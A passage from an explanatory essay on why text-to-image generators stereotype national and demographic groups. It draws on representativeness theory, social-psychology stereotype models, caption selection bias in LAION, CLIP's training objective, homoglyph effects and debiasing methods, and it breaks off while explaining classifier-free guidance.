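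A type can stand out with a much lower ratio than 10. An early draft of *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of the belief that Florida's residents are elderly. People aged 65 or over make up 17.3% of Florida's population and 13.5% of the country's. That ratio of 1.3 is still the highest of any age bracket, although the largest bracket in Florida is 19 to 44. With θ = 1, however, the formula raises the believed share of older people only from 17% to 22%. Explaining why someone would imagine everyone in Florida as old requires a more extreme version of the theory, in which people recall only the most representative type.

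The theory predicts the worst errors when groups are similar. If two groups rank their types in the same order, from most to least common, the most common type can't be the most distinctive one for both, so at least one group is stereotyped by a less common type. When groups differ sharply, the most distinctive type may also be the most common. Blond hair, for example, is common among Swedes and also distinguishes them from dark-haired Europeans.

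Prototype and exemplar theories are older accounts of how people represent categories. In prototype theory, people store a summary of a category's typical features, so they should picture an Irish person with brown hair. In exemplar theory, people store individual members they have seen and compare new cases with them, so they could picture red hair if most of the Irish people they remember, perhaps from films, are redheads. (Bordalo and colleagues use "exemplar" differently, for the type with the highest ratio.) Neither theory, in its simplest form, needs a comparison group.

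Bordalo and colleagues tested that difference by showing people 25 cartoon girls next to 25 cartoon boys for 15 seconds. The girls wore 13 purple shirts and 12 green ones. For some participants the boys wore the same mix, and for others the boys' green shirts were replaced with blue, so that only girls wore green. The share of participants who said a group's rarer colour was its most common rose from 35% to 46% when that colour was unique to the group. The girls' shirts were the same in both conditions, so the simple prototype and exemplar accounts have difficulty explaining this result. But the effect is modest. In experiments of this kind, where the types have no natural order, results went in the predicted direction in five of six samples, compared with three of five where the types were ordered.

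Survey data on American politics also fit the theory. Respondents exaggerated the gap between conservatives and liberals in 109 of 111 comparisons. They erred by 1.06 points on a six-point scale on a question where the distinctive conservative answers weren't the most common, but by only 0.09 points on one where the distinctive answer was also the most common. In the best-fitting version of the theory, people neglect the least distinctive positions rather than thinking only of the most distinctive one. That distortion is much milder than hats appearing in 99 of 100 pictures, although beliefs about politics and pictures of people aren't directly comparable.

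Representativeness could explain the turbans in Midjourney's Indian portraits, since a pagri is much rarer in most other countries. It doesn't directly explain the 99 men, because men are about as common in India as anywhere else. Bordalo and colleagues allow a type to combine several attributes, and "an old man in a turban" is more distinctive than "a man", so the model may depict the turban together with the gender and age of its stereotypical wearer. This is speculative, but an audit could test it by checking whether prompts for groups whose best-known costume is a woman's produce mostly pictures of women.

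### Warmth, competence and beliefs

Bordalo and colleagues mostly take the relevant dimension, such as hair colour or age, as given. They note that the Irish may seem red-haired next to other Europeans but Catholic next to the Scots, though they don't explain in general which dimensions come to mind. Social psychologists have proposed some general explanations.

According to the stereotype content model, people judge other groups on warmth (whether the group means well) and competence (whether it can act on its intentions). Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002), in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, argue that many groups score high on one and low on the other. In their model, others see elderly and disabled people as warm but not competent, rich people and Asians as competent but cold, and welfare recipients as low on both. In one study, 73 students and 38 other adults rated how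 American society views 23 groups on traits such as "sincere" and "intelligent", so their answers are evidence of shared stereotypes more than of private opinions.

The model also predicts that high status makes a group seem competent and that competition with other people makes it seem cold. A flattering trait can therefore be part of a prejudice, as when people like a group for being harmless. The DALL·E picture in which a disabled person watched someone else lead a meeting fits this pattern well, because it could suggest that the person lacked competence without making them look unpleasant.

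Koch, Imhoff and colleagues (2016) presented the ABC model in *The ABC of Stereotypes About Groups*, objecting that earlier research had limited people to warmth and competence in advance. They instead asked people how similar various groups were, without telling them what to compare, and then looked for the dimensions that best predicted the answers. Across seven studies with 4,451 participants, people mainly sorted groups by agency, meaning power and socioeconomic success, and then by beliefs, from conservative to progressive. Communion, which is close to warmth, emerged from the other two and was not a separate dimension.

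The disagreement has narrowed since. Abele, Ellemers and colleagues (2021), in *Navigating the Social World*, brought together proponents of both models and three others, who agreed on a vertical dimension (getting ahead) and a horizontal one (getting along), with beliefs as a third in some contexts. The models had also disagreed about which dimension has priority, and their proponents concluded that this depends on the criterion. People process the horizontal dimension faster and give it more subjective weight, but the vertical dimension is more informative for practical purposes. In the ABC model, people judge a group to be warmer when it resembles them in status and beliefs, so they agree less about a group's warmth than about its status or beliefs.

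Both models predict traits rather than specific items such as sombreros, and a picture can suggest a trait only through things like posture, clothing and surroundings. The models are therefore more useful for explaining why a generator puts one group in a smart office and another in a broken hut than for explaining why it puts a group in national costume.

### Trait prompts in image generators

In *A Friendly Face*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023) used the ABC model to test image generators. They named a trait in each prompt and looked at who appeared, whereas the usual method is to name a group and look for traits. They used the prompt "portrait of a [adjective] person" with 16 pairs of opposites, such as "poor" and "wealthy" or "traditional" and "modern". In October 2022, they made 12 images per adjective with each of DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 1.5, then rated the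 gender, skin colour and age of the people in them.

The researchers based their predictions on surveys of North American stereotypes. For example, they expected high-agency words to produce more men, lighter skin and older faces, and high-communion words to produce more women. They made 24 predictions, counting each model separately. At the 5% significance level, the results supported eight predictions, went in the opposite direction for five, and showed no significant difference for the other eleven.

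Midjourney matched the surveys on gender, producing more men for words like "dominating" and more women for words like "powerless". DALL·E produced mostly men, with no significant gender difference between opposite words. DALL·E and Stable Diffusion produced lighter-skinned people for words such as "threatening" than for their opposites, which contradicts the stereotype. But all three models linked "poor" with darker-skinned men and "traditional" with darker-skinned women. For "traditional", Midjourney showed women in the traditional dress of various cultures.

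Fraser and colleagues call their results preliminary because the samples were small and the prompts nearly identical. The raters also agreed only moderately about skin colour, with kappas between 0.54 and 0.64. But the models' designs give some reason to expect real differences between them. OpenAI had already changed DALL·E 2 to diversify the people it generates from underspecified prompts. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion were designed to produce attractive artwork, which Fraser and colleagues suggest could favour young and female subjects whatever adjective the prompt contains. A generator's output can therefore depart from a social stereotype when design choices like these have a stronger effect.

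These results are also only indirect evidence about identity prompts. A trait prompt concerns P(group | trait), while an identity prompt concerns P(trait | group), and the two can differ greatly. Bordalo and colleagues point out that a random red-haired person is very unlikely to be Irish, because the Irish are a tiny share of the world's population. A generator could show almost no Irish-looking people for "a red-haired person" and still give nearly every "Irish person" red hair.

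### Seeing other groups as alike

A stereotype can exaggerate a group's distinctive features without making its members seem more alike, both in theory and in pictures. The real distribution of Irish hair colour in the table has an entropy of 1.36 bits. At θ = 1 the imagined distribution is slightly more varied, at 1.41 bits, because it has more redheads but still plenty of other people. Variety falls only with stronger distortion, to 0.89 bits at θ = 2. Bordalo and colleagues also show that their theory predicts others will overestimate the variety of a group with unusually many people at both extremes.

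In psychology, outgroup homogeneity is the tendency to see members of other groups as more alike than members of one's own. Boldry, Gaertner and Quinn (2007) combined 177 effect sizes from 12,078 participants and found a "small but reliable" effect. The effect may also be selective. *Asymmetric cognitive learning mechanisms underlying the persistence of intergroup bias* found that people attributed one outgroup member's bad behaviour to the rest of the group, but did not do the same with good behaviour.

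Chappe and Brauer (2008), in *Stereotypes and perceived variability within groups*, found almost no evidence that a group's size or status affects outgroup homogeneity. Their finding gives little support for explaining the sameness of minority faces in generated images by the minority's size or low status. They also cite research suggesting that members of advantaged groups actually vary more, which could explain some of the differences in perceived variety. This is another reason to compare generated images with real photographs of the same group before calling the generated ones too uniform.

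An image model doesn't belong to a group, so it has no outgroup in the psychological sense. The bias could still reach it through the people who chose and described its training pictures. But a small effect in human judgement seems unlikely to produce 99 near-identical portraits unless something else amplifies it.

Markedness is the habit of naming only what departs from an assumed default. People say "a male nurse" more readily than "a female nurse" because they assume that a nurse is a woman. This habit also enters the text that image models learn from. Fraser and colleagues cite van Miltenburg's finding that captions in Flickr30k, a collection of described photographs, rarely mention a baby's race unless the baby is Black or Asian.

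Markedness affects which features seem representative because the unmarked group often becomes the comparison group. Bordalo and colleagues, for instance, use white Americans as the comparison group for stereotypes of African Americans. If everyone in a group has dark brown hair, the trait is only 1.2 times as common there as in the world as a whole, where 85% of people have it, but twice as common as among the Irish. If the assumed default is a light-skinned Westerner, features that most of humanity shares can seem distinctive.

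### When the user wants a recognisable group

Someone who types "an Irish person" instead of "a person" presumably wants the extra word to change the picture. If nothing in the picture suggests Ireland, the generator may seem to have ignored the request. Distinctive features solve this problem by making the group recognisable. If red hair is ten times as common among Irish people as among everyone else, seeing it multiplies the odds that a person is Irish by ten. An illustrator may need viewers to recognise a character at a glance, and many people are proud of clothing that outsiders treat as a cliché. Removing every distinctive feature could also make all groups look like the model's default person, which would be little improvement.

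This is a good argument for using distinctive cues in some pictures, but not for putting the same cue in all of them, because a feature can identify a group well even when few of its members have it. Bordalo and colleagues quote the psychologist David Schneider's example that people who nurse babies are female, but most women aren't nursing at any given time. Red hair can be good evidence that someone is Irish even though 90% of Irish people don't have it.

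Several weak cues can combine to make a picture recognisably Irish. If four features are each twice as common among the Irish as elsewhere and occur independently, together they multiply the odds that a person is Irish by 2⁴ = 16, which is more than red hair does alone. Those features could be details of a street, a school uniform or a sports shirt, and the next picture could use four others, so a set of images can be recognisable throughout without repeating any feature. Some pictures might be harder to place, but so are some photographs of real Irish people, and a caption can supply the nationality.

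Fraser and colleagues discuss "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", a principle that Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran proposed for underspecified prompts. If a prompt leaves something open, the generator should return a varied set of images that covers the possibilities. "An Irish person" specifies nationality but not hair, age, clothing or occupation. An advertiser who needs one instantly recognisable picture can choose it from the set or ask for red hair explicitly.

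In Dai and colleagues' study, Qwen-Image responded more weakly to requests for the opposite of a stereotype. This suggests that users can add a missing stereotype more easily than they can remove one the model supplies by default, though most of the study's scenes didn't concern nationality.

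## What captions and text encoders teach about a group

An image generator learns what "Indian" or "Irish" looks like from pictures whose captions contain the word. Most photographs of Indian people have no such caption. If a company posts a picture of a woman at her desk in Mumbai under the heading "Our finance team", the picture can teach a generator about offices and finance teams, but not about the word "Indian". The meaning a generator learns for the word therefore depends on when caption writers think it is worth including.

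### How captions select the pictures

Veldia, the invented country where one person in ten wears a wide felt hat, shows how strong this selection can be. Suppose people captioning photographs of Veldians mention the nationality 60% of the time when the hat is visible, but only 5% of the time when it isn't, because nothing else in the picture brings Veldia to mind. Among photographs of 1,000 randomly chosen Veldians, 100 show the hat, and 60 of their captions include "Veldian". Of the other 900 captions, 45 include it. A generator would learn the word from these 105 pictures, 57% of which show the hat.

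Photographers and developers can narrow the set further. If travellers and picture agencies look for the hat, it may appear in 30% of photographs instead of 10%. Developers may then filter the pictures. According to *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022), the makers of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned pictures from the web, used CLIP to discard pairs whose text and picture matched poorly. If CLIP associates the hat with the word "Veldian", such a filter will favour pictures of the hat. The table assumes that the filter keeps 80% of pictures with the hat and 40% of those without it, and that eight in ten people who wear the hat are men.

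| Pictures | Show the hat | Show a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Random Veldians | 10% | 50% |
| Those with "Veldian" in the caption | 57% | 34% |
| The same, if photographers look for the hat | 84% | 25% |
| The same, after filtering | 91% | 23% |

In this example, the share of women falls because most people who wear the hat are men. This happens before the generator makes any images, even though every caption is accurate and none mentions gender. Nearly everyone who wears a pagri is a man too, so similar selection could account for many of the men in Midjourney's Indian portraits, though outsiders can't check this without its training data.

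In general, let m(t) be the share of captions that name the group G when the picture shows type t. The captioned pictures then show each type at the rate

P(t | G, named) = P(t | G) · m(t) / Σₛ P(s | G) · m(s)

This is Bordalo and colleagues' formula for a stereotype, with m(t) in place of R(t)^θ. If people are more likely to name someone's nationality the more distinctive that person looks, a generator could acquire the stereotype just by learning its captions accurately.

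### What caption writers mention

Reporting bias is the tendency to write about the unusual and omit the obvious. People rarely write that a banana is yellow, for example, so a program that relies on captions might infer that few bananas are yellow. Gordon and Van Durme discussed this bias in 2013 as a problem for programs meant to learn facts about the world from text, and Misra and colleagues addressed it in image labels in 2016.

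Descriptions of people follow a similar pattern. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) cites Van Miltenburg's 2016 finding about babies' race in Flickr30k captions as evidence of stereotyping in crowd-written descriptions. Those writers were describing strangers' photographs. Captions on the open web have other purposes, such as selling a picture or reporting news, so the pattern could be different there.

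Captions tend to mention a person's gender more often when it is unusual for the occupation. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) examined captions that mention an occupation in LAION, Stable Diffusion's training collection. On average, 59.5% of them also gave the person's gender, but for mechanics the figure was 68% for women and only 30% for men. Across 62 occupations, those whose pictures showed more women tended to have a smaller share of captions with a female word (a correlation of −0.46).

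This habit can skew what a neutral prompt such as "a mechanic" refers to. At those rates, if women were 20% of all pictured mechanics, they would be only 10% of the mechanics whose captions don't mention gender. For nationality, the same habit can produce a stereotype of the group, because the captions that name it would mostly describe people whose appearance prompted someone to mention it.

The evidence for nationality is much less direct. To estimate m(t) for Indians, researchers would need to find the pictures of Indian people whose captions don't identify them as Indian, which is difficult because the caption is often the only sign of nationality.

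### Who appears in LAION, and doing what

The language of a caption also affects what a model learns about a group. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 learned from the English part of LAION-5B, about 2.3 billion image-caption pairs. Veldians writing about each other in their own language would have little reason to use the word "Veldian", and an English-only collection would leave out their captions anyway. More of the remaining captions would come from foreigners, who would have more reason to mention the nationality.

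The data OpenAI collected to train CLIP has a related bias. Wolfe and Caliskan report that OpenAI built its list of search queries largely from frequent words, word pairs and article titles in English Wikipedia. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021) warns that a dataset of Flickr photographs is also culturally biased, because of both where the pictures came from and the use of English.

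Stock photography probably adds to the selection. Seshadri and colleagues quote one caption that describes a "smiling young female mechanic" inspecting a car part in a repair shop, which reads like a stock agency's description. Agencies write for buyers who search by keyword, so they have a reason to name a nationality when it's the picture's selling point.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) is the largest audit of the people in such a collection. It used software to label the apparent gender and ethnicity of almost 200 million people in 107.5 million pictures. Men made up 42% of them and women 35%. About 28% appeared white, four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. More than half had no visible sign of ethnicity, so white people were well over half of those with an ethnicity label. This roughly matches the 63% that AlDahoul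 and colleagues found in a smaller sample of LAION faces.

To find what each group's pictures are about, the researchers had another model describe every person, sorted the descriptions into topics, and calculated the pointwise mutual information between each identity i and topic t:

PMI(i, t) = log [ P(i, t) / (P(i) · P(t)) ] = log [ P(t | i) / P(t) ]

This measure is the logarithm of a representativeness ratio that compares each group with everyone in the dataset. The leading topics for Middle Eastern men included Islam, weapons, the military and deserts. Those for South Asian men included kabaddi, cricket and Bollywood, and those for Southeast Asian women included markets, fruit and natural medicine. The topics for white men included men's health, ageing and management, and those for white women included pregnancy and flowers, all of which could apply to people of any ethnicity.

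These lists resemble the stereotypes that audits find in generated pictures, but they partly reflect the method. PMI ranks topics by how distinctive they are, so it would return distinctive topics even for a group whose pictures were mostly ordinary. The ethnicity labels have a similar problem. Girrbach and colleagues trained their classifier on pictures whose captions contained words linked to each group, and kept only the pictures on which three other models agreed. The classifier therefore learned each group from its most recognisable members. It may label a Latino accountant in a plain suit as white or "unclear", which would make the pictures it does label Latino more stereotyped than the full set of Latino pictures.

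The original web captions also contain associations that the pictures alone might not. Among pictures whose captions included any of 63 crime-related words, the share of Middle Eastern people was 206% higher than usual and the share of Black people was 51% higher, while the shares of white and East Asian people were 22% lower. Captions were also most often negative for pictures showing Middle Eastern people, at 40%.

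A larger dataset doesn't necessarily reduce bias. Girrbach and colleagues cite two studies that found more bias after LAION grew from 400 million image-text pairs to 2 billion.

They also tested how well the training data predict generated pictures. For each of more than 2,000 words for people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they compared the share of women in LAION-400M pictures whose captions contained the word with the share in up to 100 pictures from Stable Diffusion. A linear fit explained 64% of the variation between words for version 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4. The figures for CLIP models were mostly similar.

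This is strong evidence that captions shape defaults. The 64% figure measures how consistently the words with more women in training also have more women in the output, not the share of the bias that comes from the data. A generator that doubled every skew in its training pictures would still fit the line perfectly. The results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white, so even a study of this size doesn't establish how closely a generator follows its captions for identity prompts.

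### The amplification paradox

Papers on bias often state that generated images are more skewed than the training data; *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) is one example. Seshadri and colleagues found the claim puzzling, because generators are trained to match their data and there is no obvious reason for them to exaggerate the skew.

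They made 500 images with Stable Diffusion for each of 62 occupations and each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a mechanic". For comparison, they took 500 training pictures per occupation whose captions mentioned it. Amplification is the extra distance from an even gender split:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those in the generated images. Their share was therefore 25 points below an even split in the training pictures and 40 points below in the generated images, an amplification of 15 points. But many training captions specified gender, as in "female engineer", and the prompt didn't. Women were also 10% of the engineers in training pictures whose captions gave no gender, so there is no amplification relative to those pictures.

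The researchers repeated this comparison for every occupation except those where the training and generated pictures leaned towards different genders. They also selected the captions closest in wording to each prompt, because a word can have several uses. Random captions with "president" describe presidents of basketball teams and local business groups, while the generator mostly drew national leaders.

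| Comparison (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | Amplification, percentage points |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions closest in wording to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Closest in wording and without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| Training captions used as prompts, without gender words | 2.05 |

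About two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappears when the captions resemble the prompts, and 95% disappears when they are identical. However, the 0.68 points that remain in the identical case understate the amplification. Many of those captions state the gender, and the generator followed such instructions 98% of the time, so there was little room for amplification. The 2.05 points for captions without gender words are a fairer estimate.

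The result also depends on the prompt. After both corrections, amplification was 1.11 points for prompts beginning "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for those beginning "A portrait photo of". Seshadri and colleagues couldn't fully explain the remaining amplification. Some may come from the text encoder, which they couldn't separate from the rest of the generator, and some from the guidance scale, which can also change who appears in the images.

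A user who types "a portrait photo of an engineer" still gets skewed output, but most of that skew already exists among the training pictures whose captions resemble the prompt. A developer who looks for the source of the skew in the sampling process may not find most of it there.

Whether a generator exaggerates a stereotype depends on how its pictures for "an Indian person" compare with training pictures that have very similar captions, not with photographs of Indian people in general. If 90% of those training pictures show a turban, a generator that draws turbans 92% of the time has barely exaggerated its training data, although it still misrepresents India.

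Seshadri and colleagues measured only gender, with two values, in response to prompts that name no group. Their numbers can't establish whether a generator makes hats wider than any in its training pictures, or repeats a few faces that were varied in training. A generator could match the share of turbans in its training captions and still do both. For open models, researchers could settle the matter with a straightforward experiment in which they collect LAION captions close to "an Indian person", score the pictures for costume and variety, and score the generator's images in the same way.

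### Machine-written captions

Many newer generators learn partly from captions that another model wrote. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that rewriting captions to resemble real prompts might reduce amplification. Machine-written captions are usually more detailed than web captions, which could also weaken some stereotypes. If a caption mentions the turban in an image, the generator can learn to link it to the word "turban" instead of to "Indian".

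But a captioning model learns from human captions, so it may also learn when to mention race. Wolfe and Caliskan had the captioning model BLIP describe 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, all with white backgrounds. BLIP mentioned the race or ethnicity of Asian people in up to 36% of captions and of Black people in up to 18%, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. It never mentioned race for white people.

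Rates like these would be enough to shift a generator's default. In a collection with equal numbers of Asian and white portraits, removing the 36% of Asian portraits whose captions include a race word would leave an unlabelled set that was 39% Asian and 61% white.

These plain portraits can't show whether BLIP names a group more often when the person wears distinctive clothing. Girrbach and colleagues print four example captions from their collection, which a newer model wrote. One describes a person in "traditional Middle Eastern attire". The others describe a woman in a blazer, a person in a T-shirt and a woman in a sweater, with no mention of ethnicity or region. Four examples that the researchers chose are weak evidence, but they all fit the Veldian pattern.

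Captioning models can also describe similar scenes differently depending on who is in them. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) used parallel images to compare descriptions of people of different races. One model, mPLUG-Owl, associated words such as "urban", "guard" and "hooded sweatshirt" with Black people, and words such as "elegant", "adventure" and "tranquility" with white people. A generator trained on such captions could learn to associate "urban" with Black people even if its training pictures showed everyone in the same places.

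Machine captions seem better at removing associations that come only from the text. Girrbach and colleagues found few crime words and a positive tone overall in their machine captions, whereas the web captions linked crime to Middle Eastern and Black people. An accurate machine caption will still mention costume, though, because it's visible in the picture. To measure the overall effect, a developer could train one generator on web captions and another on machine captions for the same pictures, then give both the same identity prompts.

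### How a group word picks up other features

The text encoder, which in Stable Diffusion is CLIP, may already associate a group's name with certain looks. Training gives CLIP a batch of pictures and penalises it when a caption t scores higher with other pictures xⱼ than with its own picture x:

loss = −log [ exp s(x, t) / Σⱼ exp s(xⱼ, t) ]

Here s is the matching score. In theory, a network that minimised this loss perfectly would produce the score

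s(x, t) = log [ p(x | t) / p(x) ] + constant

The ratio compares how common a picture is under that caption with how common it is overall, so it is again a kind of representativeness. If the felt hat appears in half of the pictures captioned "Veldian" but in only one picture in 10,000 overall, it raises the score greatly. Brown eyes hardly raise it, even if every Veldian has them. CLIP only approximates this ratio, but its training clearly favours distinctive features.

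The image generator learns separately which pictures go with which embeddings, so it doesn't automatically inherit this preference. If it has seen thousands of pictures with captions like "a Veldian person", it can learn how often they show the hat, whatever CLIP's scores are. The encoder's associations should matter most for rare words and unusual combinations, where the generator has to extrapolate from similar embeddings.

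In their main experiments, Wolfe and Caliskan used photos from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects were all recruited in the United States. When the researchers asked BLIP whether each person was American, the output was "yes" for 97% of white people, 68% of Black people, 61% of Latino people and 3% of Asian people. In CLIP, white faces were closer than Asian faces to words such as "we" and "familiar", but white and Black faces showed no such difference.

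They then tested an early kind of image generator that repeatedly alters a starting picture to raise its CLIP score for a text. Given the portraits and the text "an American person", it lightened people's skin. For Black people, a patch of forehead became 35% brighter after 80 rounds. This is an extreme test because the program searches for the highest-scoring picture, which is the most distinctive one, while Stable Diffusion only uses CLIP's embedding as an input. The program had also learned to make art, so some of the brightening could come from the painting style. Still, the experiment shows that CLIP associates the word "American" with lighter skin.

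Other group words have emotional associations. *MultiModal Bias* (2023) compared CLIP's embeddings of pictures with its embeddings of pleasant and unpleasant phrases. Pictures of Arab, Chinese and Mexican people were closer to the unpleasant phrases than pictures of Americans were, and pictures representing Islam and Judaism were closer than those representing Christianity. Such associations might explain why a generator adds a broken house or an old car that the prompt doesn't mention, but the training pictures could explain it just as well.

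### One character from another alphabet

The clearest evidence that the encoder itself can add cultural features comes from prompts that don't name any group. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) replaced one letter in a prompt with a homoglyph, a character from another script that looks almost the same. When only the "o" in "of" was changed to a Korean, Indian or Arabic character in "A photo of an actress", DALL·E 2 produced women with the facial features, clothing and jewellery it associated with that culture. A Greek "A" at the start of "A city in bright sunshine" produced Greek architecture, and two of the four pictures looked like Athens.

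Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed a similar but sometimes weaker effect. To find the cause, Struppek and colleagues calculated the difference between CLIP's embeddings of Latin and non-Latin characters, then added it to the embedding of an ordinary English prompt without changing the prompt's text. The same cultural features appeared. Because this experiment changed the encoder's output directly, it is much stronger evidence of the cause than a correlation between embeddings and pictures.

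They also measured how closely CLIP associates characters from five scripts with words for the matching cultures. The effect sizes ranged from 1.07 standard deviations for characters used in African languages to 1.86 for Cyrillic, and all were statistically significant. A multilingual version of CLIP, trained on a hundred languages, showed no significant effect for any script. Caption selection is again the likely reason, since a Korean character in a mostly English collection appears mainly next to Korean subjects, while a multilingual collection also has Korean captions about cats, cars and everything else.

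The letter "ọ" is used in Vietnamese and in an alphabet for African languages. Adding it to a prompt produced Vietnamese features in DALL·E 2's images and African ones in Stable Diffusion's, so a symbol's effect can depend on which pictures accompanied it in training.

The experiment with look-alike characters is useful because the changed letter has no meaning in the sentence, so the stereotypes can't be explained as the generator only following the user's request. Ordinary prompts also produce stereotyped pictures, but it is less certain that the word "Indian" works through the encoder to the same degree, since the generator was trained on many captions containing that word and can learn about it directly.

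### From the embedding to the whole picture

A word for a demographic group often changes more of an image than the person it describes. When Bianchi and colleagues asked for an African man and an American man together next to a house, the house looked more like the one in a picture of an American man alone, even though neither "African" nor "American" described the house.

Gender words have similar effects. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) compared sets of three prompts that differed only in "person", "man" or "woman", using the same starting noise for all three. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the embedding of the neutral prompt was more similar to the masculine one (0.931) than to the feminine one (0.909). The same was true after denoising (0.798 against 0.770) and, by every measure they tried, in the finished pictures.

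They conclude that the bias originates in the text embedding. The order of events is consistent with that, but the sizes of the gaps are less convincing evidence. In versions 2.0 and 2.1, which use a different CLIP encoder, the gap between the embeddings was only 0.002, but the gap after denoising was still 0.023 and 0.027. Either the generator is very sensitive to small differences in the text, or it adds much of the bias itself.

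Wu and colleagues also examined cross-attention, the mechanism that connects the text to parts of the picture:

output = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) · V

Each region of the picture supplies a query in Q, and each position in the text supplies a key in K and a value in V. The closer a region's query is to a position's key, the more weight that position's value gets in that region. The constant d is the length of the vectors. By recording these weights, the researchers could map which regions each word influenced. They could then sort the objects in a picture by whether the prompt mentioned them and whether a word's map covered them.

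Objects mentioned in the prompt appeared about equally often for men and women in most of the datasets, but the frequency of unmentioned objects differed significantly in all of them. Suits, bow ties and sports players appeared more often for men, and dresses, children and food appeared more often for women. The gender word therefore mostly affected what the prompt left unspecified. If nationality words work the same way, the word "Indian" in "an Indian person" could affect almost everything in the picture, because the prompt specifies so little else.

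The attention maps may be less informative than they seem. CLIP outputs a vector for each word, one for an end-of-text marker, and more for the padding after it. In experiments on Stable Diffusion, *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) found that blanking out the words' vectors, or replacing them with copies of the end-of-text vector, produced similar pictures, but keeping only the words' vectors ruined the pictures. Because CLIP processes text from left to right, the later vectors can summarize the whole prompt, and the generator apparently relies on that summary.

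A map for the word "woman" may therefore miss most of the word's influence. This doesn't affect Wu and colleagues' main result, because the difference between mentioned and unmentioned objects doesn't depend on the maps. The finding also suggests why a group word changes houses and backgrounds, since a summary of the whole prompt doesn't tie "African" only to the man.

The shorter the prompt, the more a group word can dominate this summary. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) measured this for a chest X-ray generator in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*. They added 24 combinations of age, sex and race to each of 36,562 short medical findings and recorded how far the CLIP embedding moved. The embeddings of findings with 1–11 words moved 2.8 times as far as those of findings with 29–59 words. The shift was roughly proportional to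 L^−0.67, where L is the length of the text, so the same demographic words would move the embedding of a five-word finding about four times as far as that of a 40-word one.

Any added phrase would presumably move a short text more than a long one, so this isn't evidence of stereotyping. It does suggest that a group word has the most influence in short identity prompts, which most audits use. Longer prompts might weaken that influence, but not reliably. In Jha and colleagues' audit, adding "rich" or "poor" had little visible effect on pictures of Bangladeshis. Newer generators that use language models as encoders may respond differently to prompt length.

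### Rebalancing the data and editing the encoder

Adding more pictures of Veldians can make them appear more often for "a person", but it won't change what "a Veldian person" looks like if the new pictures come from the same source. If 57% of the captioned pictures show hats, the generator will still learn that 57% of Veldians wear hats when there are twice as many pictures. Changing how it depicts Veldians requires changing the mix of pictures within the group.

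Better captions could do this without any new photographs. If someone added "Veldian" to the caption of every Veldian in the original 1,000 pictures, the share with hats would fall from 57% to 10%. If photographers had looked for Veldians with hats, the share would fall only to 30%, and correcting the rest would require other pictures. AlDahoul and colleagues made SDXL's Middle Eastern faces much less alike by training it further on varied portraits, so new pictures can work.

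Rebalancing is harder for combinations of attributes, because developers may have few or no images to give more weight to. In the X-ray data that Ibrahim and colleagues used, the rarest combinations of age, sex and race had only 47–92 images each, and adding a rare disease often left none.

Ibrahim and colleagues moved age, sex and race out of the prompt. Their system encodes each separately and passes them to the generator alongside the medical text, so it can combine an age learned from one group with a sex and race learned from others. They removed 16 combinations of age, sex and race from the training data, eight at a time, and their system produced the most realistic X-rays for all 16 by their main measure. It also covered more of the variety in real X-rays than a standard generator did (0.139 against 0.084, where 1 is complete coverage), although another measure of variety favoured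 the standard generator.

Separate inputs might also stop "Indian" from influencing the clothes and the background, but experiments on X-rays can't show this because X-rays have neither. The method also needs a demographic label for every training picture. For photographs from the web, those labels would have to come from captions or classifiers, which brings back the selection problem.

Editing the encoder requires less retraining than replacing it. To remove the effect of look-alike characters, Struppek and colleagues trained a copy of CLIP's text encoder for 500 steps to give a prompt with a foreign "o" the same embedding as the original encoder gave the prompt with a normal one. Nearly all of the cultural effect disappeared, and a standard measure of image quality hardly changed (17.05 before and 17.22 after, where lower is better). The generator needed no retraining, whereas replacing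 CLIP with the multilingual encoder would have required retraining or at least adapting the generator, because the embeddings would be different.

This repair worked so well partly because it was obvious that a Greek "o" in an English word should mean the same as a Latin one. Wu and colleagues recommend debiasing the text embeddings for gender, where a developer could at least aim to put "person" equally close to "man" and "woman". "Indian" has no equally obvious target. Moving its embedding towards "person" would remove some clichés, but it would also make the pictures look more like the model's default person, who often isn't Indian. A more promising target might be the average of many specific prompts, such as "an Indian nurse" and "an Indian teenager at a bus stop", provided the generator was trained on enough ordinary pictures to draw such people.

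## How classifier-free guidance changes the image distribution

A generator that learned its captions perfectly could still produce a different mix of pictures from the one it learned. Almost all modern text-to-image diffusion models use classifier-free guidance, which changes how likely each picture is. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) proposed the method as a way to improve individual images while giving up some variety.

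At each denoising step, the program runs the network twice, once with the user's prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅. It then combines the two noise predictions:

ε̂ = ε(x,∅) + w[ε(x,c) − ε(x,∅)]

The guidance scale w multiplies the part in square brackets, which is the difference the prompt makes to the prediction. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the result is the ordinary prompted prediction. Above 1, the result goes past the prompted prediction. If the network's prediction for some value in the picture is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, guidance at w = 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1. Flow models combine their predicted directions in the same way.

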